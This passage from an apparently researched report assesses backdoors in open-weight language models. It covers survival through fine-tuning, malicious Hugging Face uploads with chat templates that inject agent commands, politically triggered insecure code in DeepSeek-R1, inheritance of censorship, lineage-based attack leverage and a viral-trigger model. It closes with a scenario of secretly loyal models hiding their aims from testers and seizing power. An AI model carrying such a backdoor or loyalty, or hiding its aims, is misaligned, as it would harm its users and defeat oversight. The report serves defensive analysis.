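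A backdoor with a trigger aimed at one industry may also be weakened when users in that industry fine-tune the model on their own work. Mada's backdoor matters only to people who work on the Linux kernel. Their data would be full of correct kernel fixes without the marker, and each one would teach the model not to add it. A drug company that fine-tuned Kaplan's model on confidential reports might correct it in the same way. The date trigger in Microsoft's example avoids this problem if the date is still in the future when the user trains the model.

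BadSeek might not survive fine-tuning either. Its altered layer makes the model act as if every prompt contained the malicious instruction, and clean training taught Llama to ignore hidden instructions of that kind. A version limited to one system prompt might last longer, because instructions that appeared only with a trigger did. The location of BadSeek's change might also help it survive, since it is in the first layer and fine-tuning altered BERT's early layers least.

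In theory, Lazarus has the best chance of surviving fine-tuning. If its neurons stay inactive on clean data, fine-tuning should barely change their outgoing weights, much like the trigger weight in the toy classifier. But it could still alter the surrounding layers so that the neurons no longer responded to the trigger or their signal no longer produced the command. Pogorelec reports no test of this.

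Such tests would be cheap, because BadSeek's weights and Kaplan's code are public and a short fine-tuning run on clean data would cost about as much for either model as planting the backdoor did.

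## What inspection of public models has found

As of early December 2026, no one has publicly confirmed a backdoor deliberately trained into the weights of a widely used open-weight model. Testers have found other problems in such models, including weak safeguards, political censorship and a tendency to write less secure code when the prompt mentions certain places or groups. Criminals also upload malicious models to model hubs, but the models that researchers have caught relied on program code, hidden files and chat templates rather than trained weights.

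### Malicious uploads

*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, carried out on 26 November 2026 for a project called Malspark. The scan found five malicious models, which had been downloaded 2,428 times in total by the next day. Hugging Face counts downloads rather than users, so the number of users affected may be lower.

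Two of the five came from an account called Mir2k, which had attached a Windows program to the end of each model file, after the weights, where the software that runs models never reads it. The program gives an attacker remote control of the computer. The chat templates were harmless at first, but on the day of the scan Mir2k replaced them with templates that made the model begin every answer with a command that would start the hidden program if the user ran it. The download figures in ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) total 1,946 for these two models. Anyone who downloaded them before the change has the program but not the malicious template.

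An account called timdedid had uploaded the other three. When the user's message contains a very common phrase, their template adds a false system instruction for an AI agent to download and run a script. Fogel and colleagues had already demonstrated this kind of attack in the laboratory. According to *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026), Hugging Face has since disabled all five models, but a copy of one was still available on Ollama, another site for sharing models.

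The scanner checks chat templates and looks for stray bytes in model files. It never runs a model, so it can't detect anything a model has learned, and the scan covered only what was online that day. The figure of five in 3.27 million is therefore not the share of public models that are malicious.

Other campaigns in 2026 had more downloads. The firm Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories, published through seven accounts, that posed as small test versions of Alibaba's Qwen2. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму* (Antipov, 2026) reports more than 32,000 downloads, 28,412 of them from one repository that contained no model. The attacker exploited a setting that lets a repository run its own Python code when someone loads the model. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) call this feature a critical security concern in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*. The attacker's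 code installed a hidden cryptocurrency miner, and some versions also gave the attacker remote access. Hugging Face's automatic checks missed it. Pluto estimates that the attacker's main wallet took in about $5,000.

The Hacker News (2026) reported that in May, a fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model reached Hugging Face's trending list and delivered a program that steals information from Windows computers. In November, the security company JFrog caught an AI agent publishing fake models that contained a password stealer instead of weights. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) says Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day and JFrog found no sign of real victims.

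### Whether a fine-tune would carry them along

Mir2k's hidden program would not normally pass to a derivative. Fine-tuning software reads the weights into memory, changes them and writes a new file, which would not include the extra bytes. Düzgün also notes that the safetensors format prevents this trick, because its loader rejects any file that the weights do not fill exactly.

A malicious chat template passes to any derivative whose maker keeps it, even in the safetensors format, which stores the template in a separate file. A derivative with timdedid's template would be as dangerous as the original, because the script comes from the internet. A derivative with Mir2k's template would still print the command, but the command searches for the hidden program inside a model file on the user's disk and would usually fail to find it. Few people are likely to have fine-tuned any of these five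 models, because GGUF is mainly a format for running models rather than training them.

The most popular of the fake Qwen2 repositories had no weights, so nobody could have fine-tuned it. A developer who tried would have infected the training server before training began. A derivative of one of the other repositories would carry the malicious code only if its maker also copied the Python files.

All these attacks leave evidence that a person can read, such as a strange template or a script that installs a miner. They also take effect as soon as someone loads or runs the model. A backdoor in the weights takes more preparation and may not survive the user's training, which could be one reason criminals have preferred ordinary malware. Alternatively, some attackers may have put backdoors in the weights without anyone noticing.

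### Government tests of Chinese models

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tests prominent Chinese models. Its *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were on average 12 times as likely as American frontier models to obey malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords.

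Any attacker can exploit these weaknesses without a secret trigger, and lighter safety training would explain them, so they are not backdoors. But they could do much the same harm to a company that builds an agent on such a model, because an attacker could hijack the agent with plain instructions.

NIST's announcement mentions no planted backdoor, but the tests it describes would be unlikely to reveal one with an obscure trigger. Some of the benchmarks are private, so outsiders cannot repeat them. The announcement also has a political purpose. In it, the US commerce secretary calls reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted".

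CAISI also measures the average share of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points that a model's answers agree with. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* reports that this model, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored about 26% in Chinese, close to DeepSeek R1-0528, but 7% in English and even less in Spanish and Arabic. Testing the model only in English would miss most of this agreement.

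The language of the prompt therefore works a little like a trigger, but this effect could arise without anyone planting it. Chinese text is more likely to come from state-controlled sources, and a model trained on it may reproduce its content. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that researchers found a similar pattern in two American models, GPT-4o and Claude Opus, which also gave more Beijing-friendly answers in Chinese than in English.

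Some later evaluations have focused on the models' capabilities. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, a joint study with the UK's AI Security Institute, covers Moonshot's July 2026 model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model's safeguards did not block requests for help with cyberattacks, which is again an open weakness rather than a hidden behaviour.

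### Insecure code from DeepSeek-R1

The finding that most resembles a backdoor comes from CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). The security company gave the full DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion weights, 50 coding tasks, pairing each with 121 descriptions of the customer, such as a financial institution in Taiwan or a healthcare provider run by Uyghurs. None of the descriptions had any bearing on the task. CrowdStrike ran each combination five times, for 30,250 prompts in total, and used a language model to judge how secure the code was.

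Without any such description, 19% of R1's answers were vulnerable. When the customer was described as an industrial control system in Tibet, 27.2% were. CrowdStrike's figure of an almost 50% increase is relative to the baseline; the absolute increase is 8.2 percentage points.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Each description produced 250 answers, so 27.2% means 68 vulnerable answers, compared with about 48 at the baseline rate. If the baseline also rests on 250 answers, and all the answers are independent, the standard error of the difference is nearly 4 points. Chance alone would then produce one or two increases this large among 120 comparisons. The judge also made mistakes, agreeing with a human on 91% of 85 sampled answers. But CrowdStrike reports that several of the differences were statistically significant, and chance is unlikely to explain why the words it singles out (Tibet,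 Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a banned religious movement) are all sensitive to the Chinese government.

CrowdStrike also found that R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time, while Western models almost never refused, a difference much too large to be chance. R1's reasoning often contained a detailed plan for the task, followed by a one-line refusal. CrowdStrike ran the weights directly, with no external filter, so the refusals must come from the weights.

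CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek probably did not train the model to write insecure code. Chinese law requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and training for that purpose may have taught the model to associate certain names with bad things. Those associations could then have affected the code it writes. Researchers have seen a similar effect, called emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in other areas.

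On this account, the behaviour depends on a condition that no attacker chose. It would be of little use to an attacker, because about three-quarters of the code for the Tibetan customer was still free of the flaws. Microsoft's scanner would also miss it, because the scanner looks for a doubling in the rate of insecure code and the rate rose by a factor of only 1.4.

CrowdStrike advises companies to test a coding assistant in the setting where they will use it, because general benchmarks do not include prompts from that setting.

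### Political censorship as a test of inheritance

Researchers can use censorship to study inheritance in real models, because the sensitive topics are well known and anyone can test for them. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) warns that products built on DeepSeek's weights could inherit its restrictions without their users knowing. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) argues that restrictions in the weights accompany every copy and fine-tune, which is a broader claim than the evidence supports.

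Chinese models' censorship of politically sensitive topics is well documented. The think tank CEIAS describes a 2026 study in which Chinese models refused 30–60% of 145 politically sensitive questions and Western models refused 0–3%. The most detailed study of this censorship in DeepSeek-R1 is *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025), which collected 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored but that three American models did not treat as harmful. R1 gave a stock answer praising China's position to 97.3% of the prompts and refused the rest outright. The researchers then gave the same prompts to related models, and separately tried to introduce the censorship into a model that lacked it.

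| Model | Prompts | Censored answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10,030 | 100% (by selection) |
| DeepSeek-V3, a general model that contributed to R1's training | The same | 13.4% |
| Six Qwen and Llama models distilled from R1 | The same | 0.15–0.30% |
| R1 1776, a version retrained to remove censorship | The same | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, trained on 1,000 reasoning examples and 30 censored answers about Taiwan | 200, about Taiwan | 95.5% |

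R1 had already censored its answers to these prompts, so almost any other model would score lower. Even so, the distilled models had lost nearly all of R1's censorship. DeepSeek made them by training existing models on about 800,000 of R1's written answers. In laboratory experiments, distillation from text seldom passed on a backdoor unless the trigger appeared in the training prompts. The little censorship that remained was mostly refusals to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre. Naseh and colleagues think it plausible that a few censored answers got into DeepSeek's training data, which would explain these refusals.

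Their own experiment supports this explanation. After training on data that included 30 censored answers about Taiwan, the student gave censored answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, while its mathematics and science scores stayed about the same. It also began to censor other Chinese political topics. Ten stock answers were enough to produce a censorship rate of 82%, and ten identical refusals produced a rate of 98.5%.

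By contrast, CrowdStrike's findings on insecure code largely carried over to one of the same distilled models, Llama 70B, often with more extreme results. This is surprising because the distilled models did not start from R1's weights, and their training data is unlikely to have included much code written for Falun Gong. CrowdStrike does not publish the distilled model's figures, so the strength of this inheritance is hard to judge. Writing insecure code and refusing a political question may also pass to a distilled model in different ways.

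The evidence on products built on Chinese models is less precise. Researchers at the China Media Project tested models from ten companies, including both original Chinese models and models built on them. Underreported China's *How Chinese AI Models Spread Propaganda and Censorship Globally* quotes their finding that "none were completely free of Chinese information guidance". This suggests that at least some of that guidance survives in derivatives, but the finding combines originals with derivatives and does not show how much each derivative kept.

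Whether a model appears to have inherited a behavior can also depend on how someone runs it. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1 differed markedly from mostly Western models on 100 questions about China, while the version hosted by Amazon did not. A difference in prompt format might be enough to cause this. Naseh and colleagues noticed that R1 skips its usual reasoning when it censors an answer, and when they started the reasoning for it, R1 fully answered 97.9% of the censored prompts. A host that always started the reasoning this way would appear to offer an uncensored model without having changed the weights.

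### Training the censorship out

The search company Perplexity made R1 1776 by retraining R1 on 40,000 multilingual prompts about roughly 300 censored topics. Naseh and colleagues found none of the censorship they were looking for in its answers to their prompts. However, when they asked two OpenAI models to compare these answers with those the original R1 gave once its reasoning had started, the models rated the original more accurate 58% and 62.5% of the time. According to one of them, GPT-4.1, one R1 1776 answer wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests.

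Other attempts have had mixed success:

- *Refusal Steering* (2025) adjusts a model's internal activity instead of retraining it. In a Qwen3 model with 80 billion weights, this cut political refusals from 92% to 24% and left its refusals of harmful requests almost intact.
- *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes versions of R1 whose makers edited or compressed the weights to remove the parts most associated with censorship. These reportedly answer sensitive questions and keep most of their benchmark performance.
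- The company CTGT trained a new model on answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash, expecting it to inherit some censorship. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reports that the findings undercut the US government's worry that Chinese open models will spread Chinese political ideas.
- *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) cites work in which refusals that follow the party line persisted even in "decensored" models.

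The last result does not necessarily contradict the zero for R1 1776. Naseh and colleagues used English prompts and looked for particular forms of censorship. A model can pass that test and still refuse prompts in another language or on a topic its developers overlooked.

Perplexity's training data covered many of the sensitive topics and paired each with a better answer, so the training corrected the censorship directly. That is different from clean fine-tuning in the sense used for backdoors. A company that fine-tunes R1 to process invoices gives it no such examples, so the censorship might well survive.

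### How a visible habit differs from a hidden backdoor

Perplexity could write 40,000 prompts because it knew which topics to cover, whereas only the attacker could write such prompts for a hidden backdoor. Ordinary users also run into censorship every day and report it, because it covers thousands of possible questions.

The same difference affects methods that look inside the model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares the internal features of different models without specifying in advance what to look for. It identifies a feature for alignment with the Chinese government in both DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, and the researchers tested the feature's effect on 30 political questions. Such methods learn from the text that researchers run through the models. Ordinary text mentions Taiwan and Tibet often enough to activate such a feature, but a feature that responds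 only to a secret phrase might never activate.

Censorship may also be more deeply trained than a typical backdoor, because a developer that must meet a legal requirement has reason to train the behaviour in many phrasings and several languages. How long censorship lasts in derivatives is therefore at best a rough guide to how long a backdoor planted with a few hundred examples would last.

### What the lack of a confirmed case shows

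How much reassurance to take from a clean record depends on how likely an inspection would have been to find a backdoor. Let p be the chance that a model has one before anyone inspects it, and s the chance that the inspection would detect it. If the inspection finds nothing, and never raises false alarms, the remaining chance is

p(1 − s) / (1 − ps).

Suppose p is 5%, a figure chosen only for illustration. A clean result from an inspection that catches 90% of backdoors lowers p to about 0.5%, while one from an inspection that catches 10% lowers it only to about 4.5%. A scan that never runs the models catches essentially no backdoors in learned behaviour, so the Malspark results leave p unchanged for these. A clean result from Microsoft's scanner would lower p more, but mainly for backdoors with simple triggers and fixed responses.

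Use by millions of people is also a kind of inspection. If a backdoor fired on one prompt in a million, a billion prompts would set it off about a thousand times, and somebody would probably notice if the behaviour was conspicuous. The lack of reports is therefore fairly good evidence against crude backdoors that fire often in popular models, but very little evidence against a backdoor whose trigger only the attacker knows and has not yet used.

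Proving that someone planted a behaviour is harder than finding it. CrowdStrike identified words that made R1 write worse code, measured the effect and had all of the model's weights, but could not establish the cause. The phrase that disabled Grok 4's safeguards appears to have got into the model by accident. To show intent, investigators would probably need evidence from outside the model, such as the training data or the developer's internal messages, which developers of open-weight models rarely publish. Without it, they might find a real backdoor and record it as an unexplained quirk.

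## How many models descend from a few bases, and what that gives an attacker

An attacker who planted a backdoor in a popular open-weight model could reach many products at once. Hundreds of thousands of public models start from a few families, and companies build private products on the same bases.

### Family trees

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, used the tags in which uploaders declare a model's parent to draw family trees for the 1.86 million models then on Hugging Face. IBM's Granite 3.1 had 18 children; five were fine-tunes and the rest were quantised copies. Only two of the 18, both fine-tunes, had children, but the family grew to 147 models over five generations.

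Some chains of fine-tunes run to nearly 40 generations, but most are short. The trees contain 191,072 links from a parent to a fine-tune. The paper's counts of longer chains imply that about 41,000 of these fine-tunes (21%) started from another fine-tune and about 11,000 (6%) were at least three steps from the top of their tree. Experiments that fine-tune a backdoored base once on clean data therefore match the most common case.

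Models several generations removed from the base have been fine-tuned several times, which could weaken a backdoor. If each round independently left 40% of backdoors working, 16% would work after two rounds and about 6% after three. But the rounds are probably not independent. A backdoor that survives one user's training is likely to be harder to remove than most, and in the Llama experiments later training revived backdoors that earlier training had disabled.

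### How concentrated descent is

Alibaba's Qwen is the largest family, but published figures for its size differ. In its spring report, Hugging Face gave a narrow figure and a broad one that included every model with a Qwen tag. Constellation Research quotes the summer report, and 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), a Chinese news article, covers the autumn one. Alibaba gave Fortune its own figure.

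| Count | Date | Qwen derivatives |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, narrow | March 2026 | Over 113,000 |
| Hugging Face, every model tagged Qwen | March 2026 | Over 200,000 |
| Hugging Face, summer report | August 2026 | 151,448 |
| Alibaba | August 2026 | Over 300,000 |
| Hugging Face, autumn report | November 2026 | Over 170,000 |

Alibaba's figure is about twice the one Hugging Face published in the same week. Alibaba may use a looser definition or include models on other hubs. In the summer report, Google's models had 82,506 derivatives. Qwen had 2.6 times as many derivatives as all of Meta's models combined, so Meta's models had about 58,000.

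A model family can include many sets of weights, however. Alibaba told Fortune that it had released more than 460 Qwen models. Spread evenly, 170,000 derivatives would come to about 370 per model. The real distribution is surely very uneven, but an intruder who altered one Qwen checkpoint would reach only the models that descend from it. An insider who poisoned training data that several Qwen models share could reach more of the family.

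Downloads are even more concentrated. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, another account of the summer report, says that 1.5% of model repositories received 99.2% of downloads, while 85.6% had fewer than 200 downloads in total. Hugging Face's spring report attributes 49.6% of downloads to the top 200 models, but this looks like a misreading of *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025). That paper gives the same percentage for the 2,875 models that ranked among the 200 most downloaded in at least one week from June 2020 to August 2025.

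Longpre and colleagues also say that downloads are a poor measure of use, because automated software keeps fetching old models that nobody runs. For many of their analyses, they therefore count only downloads from a model's first year. On this measure, Google, Meta and OpenAI had 40–60% of downloads before late 2022. Their share then fell sharply as hobbyists took up image generators, and concentration began to rise again in 2025. DeepSeek and Qwen together had 14% of downloads of models created in the year to August 2025.

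Three accounts that mostly repackage other developers' models in convenient formats had more than 22%. Unsloth, the third-largest source of derivatives in the summer report, is also an intermediary. It publishes compressed copies and copies prepared for fine-tuning, many of them of Qwen models. An intruder who took over such an account could reach users of several model families without compromising any of the original developers. None of these reports describes such a break-in.

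### Missing and mistaken parents

Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) note in *modelDNA* that nobody checks the parent models that uploaders declare, and that over 60% of models on the hub document no parentage. An unknown share of these are derivatives whose makers left the field blank, and the rest are original models.

Some declared parents also can't be identified. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) discarded links to generic names and to folders on the uploader's computer. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (2026) recovers some missing links by combining the tags with other metadata, including the model card. But Laufer and colleagues found that documentation shrinks from parent to child, with the parent's model card on average about twice as long as the child's.

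A model's weights are better evidence of its parent than the uploader's declaration. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, whereas models trained separately have very different weights. *Spanner* (2026) used a measure of distance between weights to check 101 declared parents and found two that did not match. In a few other cases, the uploader had named a close relative of the true parent. Eight models listed Qwen3-1.7B as their parent, but on one measure their weights were about 100 times closer to Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the version before chat training. If someone had tampered only with the uploaded Base file, a warning based on declared parents would have missed all eight.

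Bin Adil and Aamir store a small sample of each model's weights as a fingerprint, so that later comparisons don't require downloading the whole model. They compared 15 models with eight possible bases. The method picked the right parent for all 13 models that had one among the eight, and raised no false alarms on the other 107 pairings. For a merge, it looks for shares λ that add up to 1 and minimise

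‖merged weights − (λ₁**w**₁ + λ₂**w**₂ + … + λₙ**w**ₙ)‖²,

where each **w** is the weights of a possible ingredient. In one test the recovered shares were within 0.011 of those the merge's maker had published.

All of this requires access to the weights, which companies seldom give for the products they sell. *Fingerprints Run in the Family* (2026) tried to infer descent from outputs alone. The researchers gave the same 400 captions to 13 public image generators and five merges, then measured how far apart the results were. The distances between models matched the known family tree only loosely (a correlation of 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement). Language models may be easier or harder to trace, but an outsider could not rely on this method to identify the base of a private product.

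### Commercial products

Products built on open-weight models include Cursor's Composer 2, which is based on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, Perplexity's R1 1776, and Tinker, a fine-tuning service from the American company Thinking Machines. Hugging Face's spring report says that all of Tinker's model options are built on open weights. A backdoor in one of those bases could pass to customers who never downloaded a model themselves. 华尔街见闻 reports that most American open models above 100 billion parameters released between January and July 2026 were adaptations of Chinese ones, though the adaptations include quantised copies and format conversions as well as fine-tunes.

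There are probably many more such products, because a company can fine-tune an open model privately and sell access to it without uploading anything. Public counts leave these products out and include many models that nobody uses, so they can be a poor guide to which bases matter. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* describes 2025 adoption of models from Moonshot and several other newer Chinese developers as quite limited, yet Cursor chose a Moonshot model for a major product.

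### The leverage argument

Shared descent could let an attacker reach many targets by altering one base model before other people download it. Some of the derivatives those people make would keep the backdoor, and companies would install them on private networks and give them access to private data. The attacker would not have to break into those networks, and would only need an input containing the trigger to reach the model. In conventional hacking, each new target takes further work. Banerjee draws this contrast in a fictional scenario in which Chinese intelligence subverts a single coding agent instead of attacking thousands of codebases one by one.

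The number of exposed systems is

number of derivatives × share that outsiders can reach × share in which the backdoor survives.

As a hypothetical example, if a base model has 10,000 derivatives and 5% of them run where outsiders can supply input, outsiders can reach 500 systems.

| Share of derivatives in which the backdoor survives | Exposed systems |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 40% | 200 |
| 90% | 450 |

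The argument depends heavily on survival, which has ranged from almost zero to 100% in experiments. Most experiments report how often a backdoor fires within one fine-tuned model, whereas the last factor in the calculation is the share of models that keep the backdoor. If all 500 systems kept a backdoor that fired on 40% of triggered inputs, an attacker who could try repeatedly would have close to 500 exposed systems rather than 200.

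Whether a backdoor survives in one derivative is correlated with whether it survives in others, because many users copy the same default settings and the learning rate alone can decide the outcome. An attacker who expected a backdoor to survive in 200 of 500 derivatives might find that it survives in hardly any, or in nearly all of them.

### What the attacker still has to do

To exploit an exposed system, an attacker still has to get the trigger to the model in a form that activates the backdoor, and the software around the model may filter, shorten or summarise what outsiders send. Banerjee suggests that a state could insert a trigger phrase into codebases that its operatives had already broken into. This would make the attack precise, but the state would lose the advantage of not having to break in.

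Banerjee also raises the possibility of a viral backdoor, but says the idea needs more scrutiny. If millions of AI agents shared a base model, one triggered agent could pass the trigger to others in ordinary messages. Suppose each triggered agent passes it to k other agents built on the same base, and the backdoor works in a fraction s of them. Each agent then triggers about k × s more at first, so the trigger spreads only if k × s is greater than 1. If s is 40%, k must be greater than 2.5. The backdoor would also have to make agents repeat the trigger, which would leave copies of it in message logs for defenders to find.

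The attacker cannot choose who downloads the base. Some of the 200 systems might be hobby projects, and their tools and permissions would differ. An instruction to upload a file of passwords does nothing in a chatbot that cannot open files. If one system in ten had both the right tools and something worth stealing, the attacker would have 20 useful targets. A backdoor that makes the model tend to write insecure code needs fewer permissions, but the attacker then has to find out where people have used the code.

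Reach also increases the risk of discovery. Suppose each operator independently has a 1% chance per year of noticing the backdoor. The chance that at least one of n operators notices is

1 − 0.99ⁿ,

which is about 87% for 200 systems and 99% for 450. One published discovery could then cost the attacker every system at once. The real risk may be lower, because operators might dismiss what they see as an ordinary error or keep it quiet, and a backdoor that has never fired gives them little to notice. An attacker can therefore stay hidden by triggering only a few systems, but then most of the reach goes unused.

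### Tracing and recall

Shared descent also helps defenders, because one careful audit of a popular base covers everything its descendants inherit from it. If someone publishes a trigger, every owner can test their own model with it in minutes, even without knowing the model's ancestry. A negative result would not rule out the backdoor, since later training can change which inputs set it off or can leave it dormant.

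The owners of models derived from a backdoored base are hard to reach. Hugging Face can disable the base model's page and could in principle flag every public model that lists it as a parent. It cannot flag derivatives whose parent field is blank or wrong unless someone compares their weights, and private deployments do not appear in any public family tree. Nobody can recall the copies that people already have. Casper and colleagues also point out that long chains of modification make it difficult to settle who is accountable for harm.

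A company can prepare for a warning by recording exactly which file it started from. Banerjee recommends signed records of a model's training process and data, with a checksum (a short code calculated from a file) at each stage. Fine-tuning changes the file and therefore its checksum, so the maker of each derivative would also have to record the parent's checksum. One missing record in a chain of five models would break the link to the base.

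Better records of training data could also strengthen an audit. Banerjee notes that a developer with a tamper-proof copy of the training data could run all of it through the finished model and watch for misbehaviour, which would reveal both the backdoor and its trigger. This would be expensive, and the developer might need to know what kind of misbehaviour to look for. Outsiders usually lack the data to try it. Longpre and colleagues found that models with disclosed and available training data fell from 79% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

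A company warned about a backdoor in its base model can repeat the fine-tuning on another base if it still has the data, but that does not undo what the old model has already done. In Banerjee's scenario, researchers discover a compromised coding agent after nine months, and its users have to rewrite the code it produced because they cannot tell which parts are safe.

### Who might try

The likely attackers differ in what they can reach and in how long they can wait for a result.

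| Attacker | Access | Possible aims | Main constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Intruders, recruited insiders or pressure on a developer | Espionage, or disruption in a crisis | Little control over which targets adopt the model |
| Developer | All the data and weights | Customers' data, or compliance with a government's demand | Loss of its business if anyone finds out |
| Insider | Some of the data or the finished weights | Money, ideology or a grudge | Colleagues' checks and training logs |
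| Criminal | A hub account, or a stolen one | Quick profit | Few downloads, and easier ways to make money |

States have the strongest reason to accept a long and uncertain wait. Banerjee cites Stuxnet, a program widely attributed to the United States and Israel, which damaged Iranian centrifuges while reporting normal readings. A state attacking through an open base would do better to hide a behaviour in an otherwise excellent model than to make the model less capable, which would be the equivalent of Stuxnet's sabotage. Users choose bases for their performance and would replace a weak one.

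It is less clear that a state could plant a backdoor from outside. The Russian Pravda network has published millions of articles on roughly 150 websites, apparently aimed at AI web crawlers. Banerjee found no good evidence that the articles had entered training data and changed how models behave. In one preliminary study, 5% of chatbot answers repeated disinformation, which the researchers attributed mostly to a lack of reliable sources about obscure topics. An insider who can see a developer's filters and edit the later training data has a much better chance of planting a backdoor.

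A developer has the easiest access to a base model, but also the most to lose if someone discovers a backdoor in it. The motive could be commercial, since a developer can plant a backdoor that later lets it recover customers' training queries. A government could also force a developer to cooperate, and the risk to the developer's reputation would then be a weaker deterrent. None of this is evidence that any particular developer has planted a backdoor.

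Criminals have less reason to put backdoors in model weights while ordinary malware brings quicker results. They may never learn which companies use a backdoored model. This could change if stealing from AI agents became profitable enough.

### Secret loyalties

Banerjee worries most about a model with a secret loyalty, which would work towards an attacker's goals in many situations without a specific trigger. Such a model would decide for itself when to act, so it falls outside the definition of a backdoor used here. Banerjee thought current models lacked the intelligence, awareness and independence for this, but expected them to gain these abilities soon.

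The case for concern assumes that training can reliably give a model a chosen disposition and that it is difficult to prove that a model has one. Banerjee finds both assumptions plausible but is fairly uncertain about them. If both hold, an attacker could create a loyal model and be confident that nobody would find out. Banerjee considers this the most severe long-term threat. A very capable model could seize power for its sponsor just as it might for itself, might hide its aims from testers, and could pass the loyalty on to models it helps to train.

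One reason for doubt is that developers struggle to give models reliable dispositions even when they work openly and with large budgets. Under the second assumption, the attacker would also have trouble confirming that the loyalty had taken hold and would still guide the model in untested situations. And users would have many chances to notice a loyalty that affects behaviour in many situations, which is why Banerjee worries much less about general political bias. The best reply is that a capable model could behave well until it had a real opportunity to act on the loyalty, and that even a modest chance of controlling a very powerful system might be worth the attempt.

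Planting the loyalty in an open base would be harder still, because it would have to survive training by thousands of users whom the attacker cannot supervise. A broad goal might survive better than a single planted phrase, since many different behaviours could serve it, or ordinary task training might gradually replace it. The experiments on clean fine-tuning tested specific planted behaviours rather than broad goals, so they offer little guidance.
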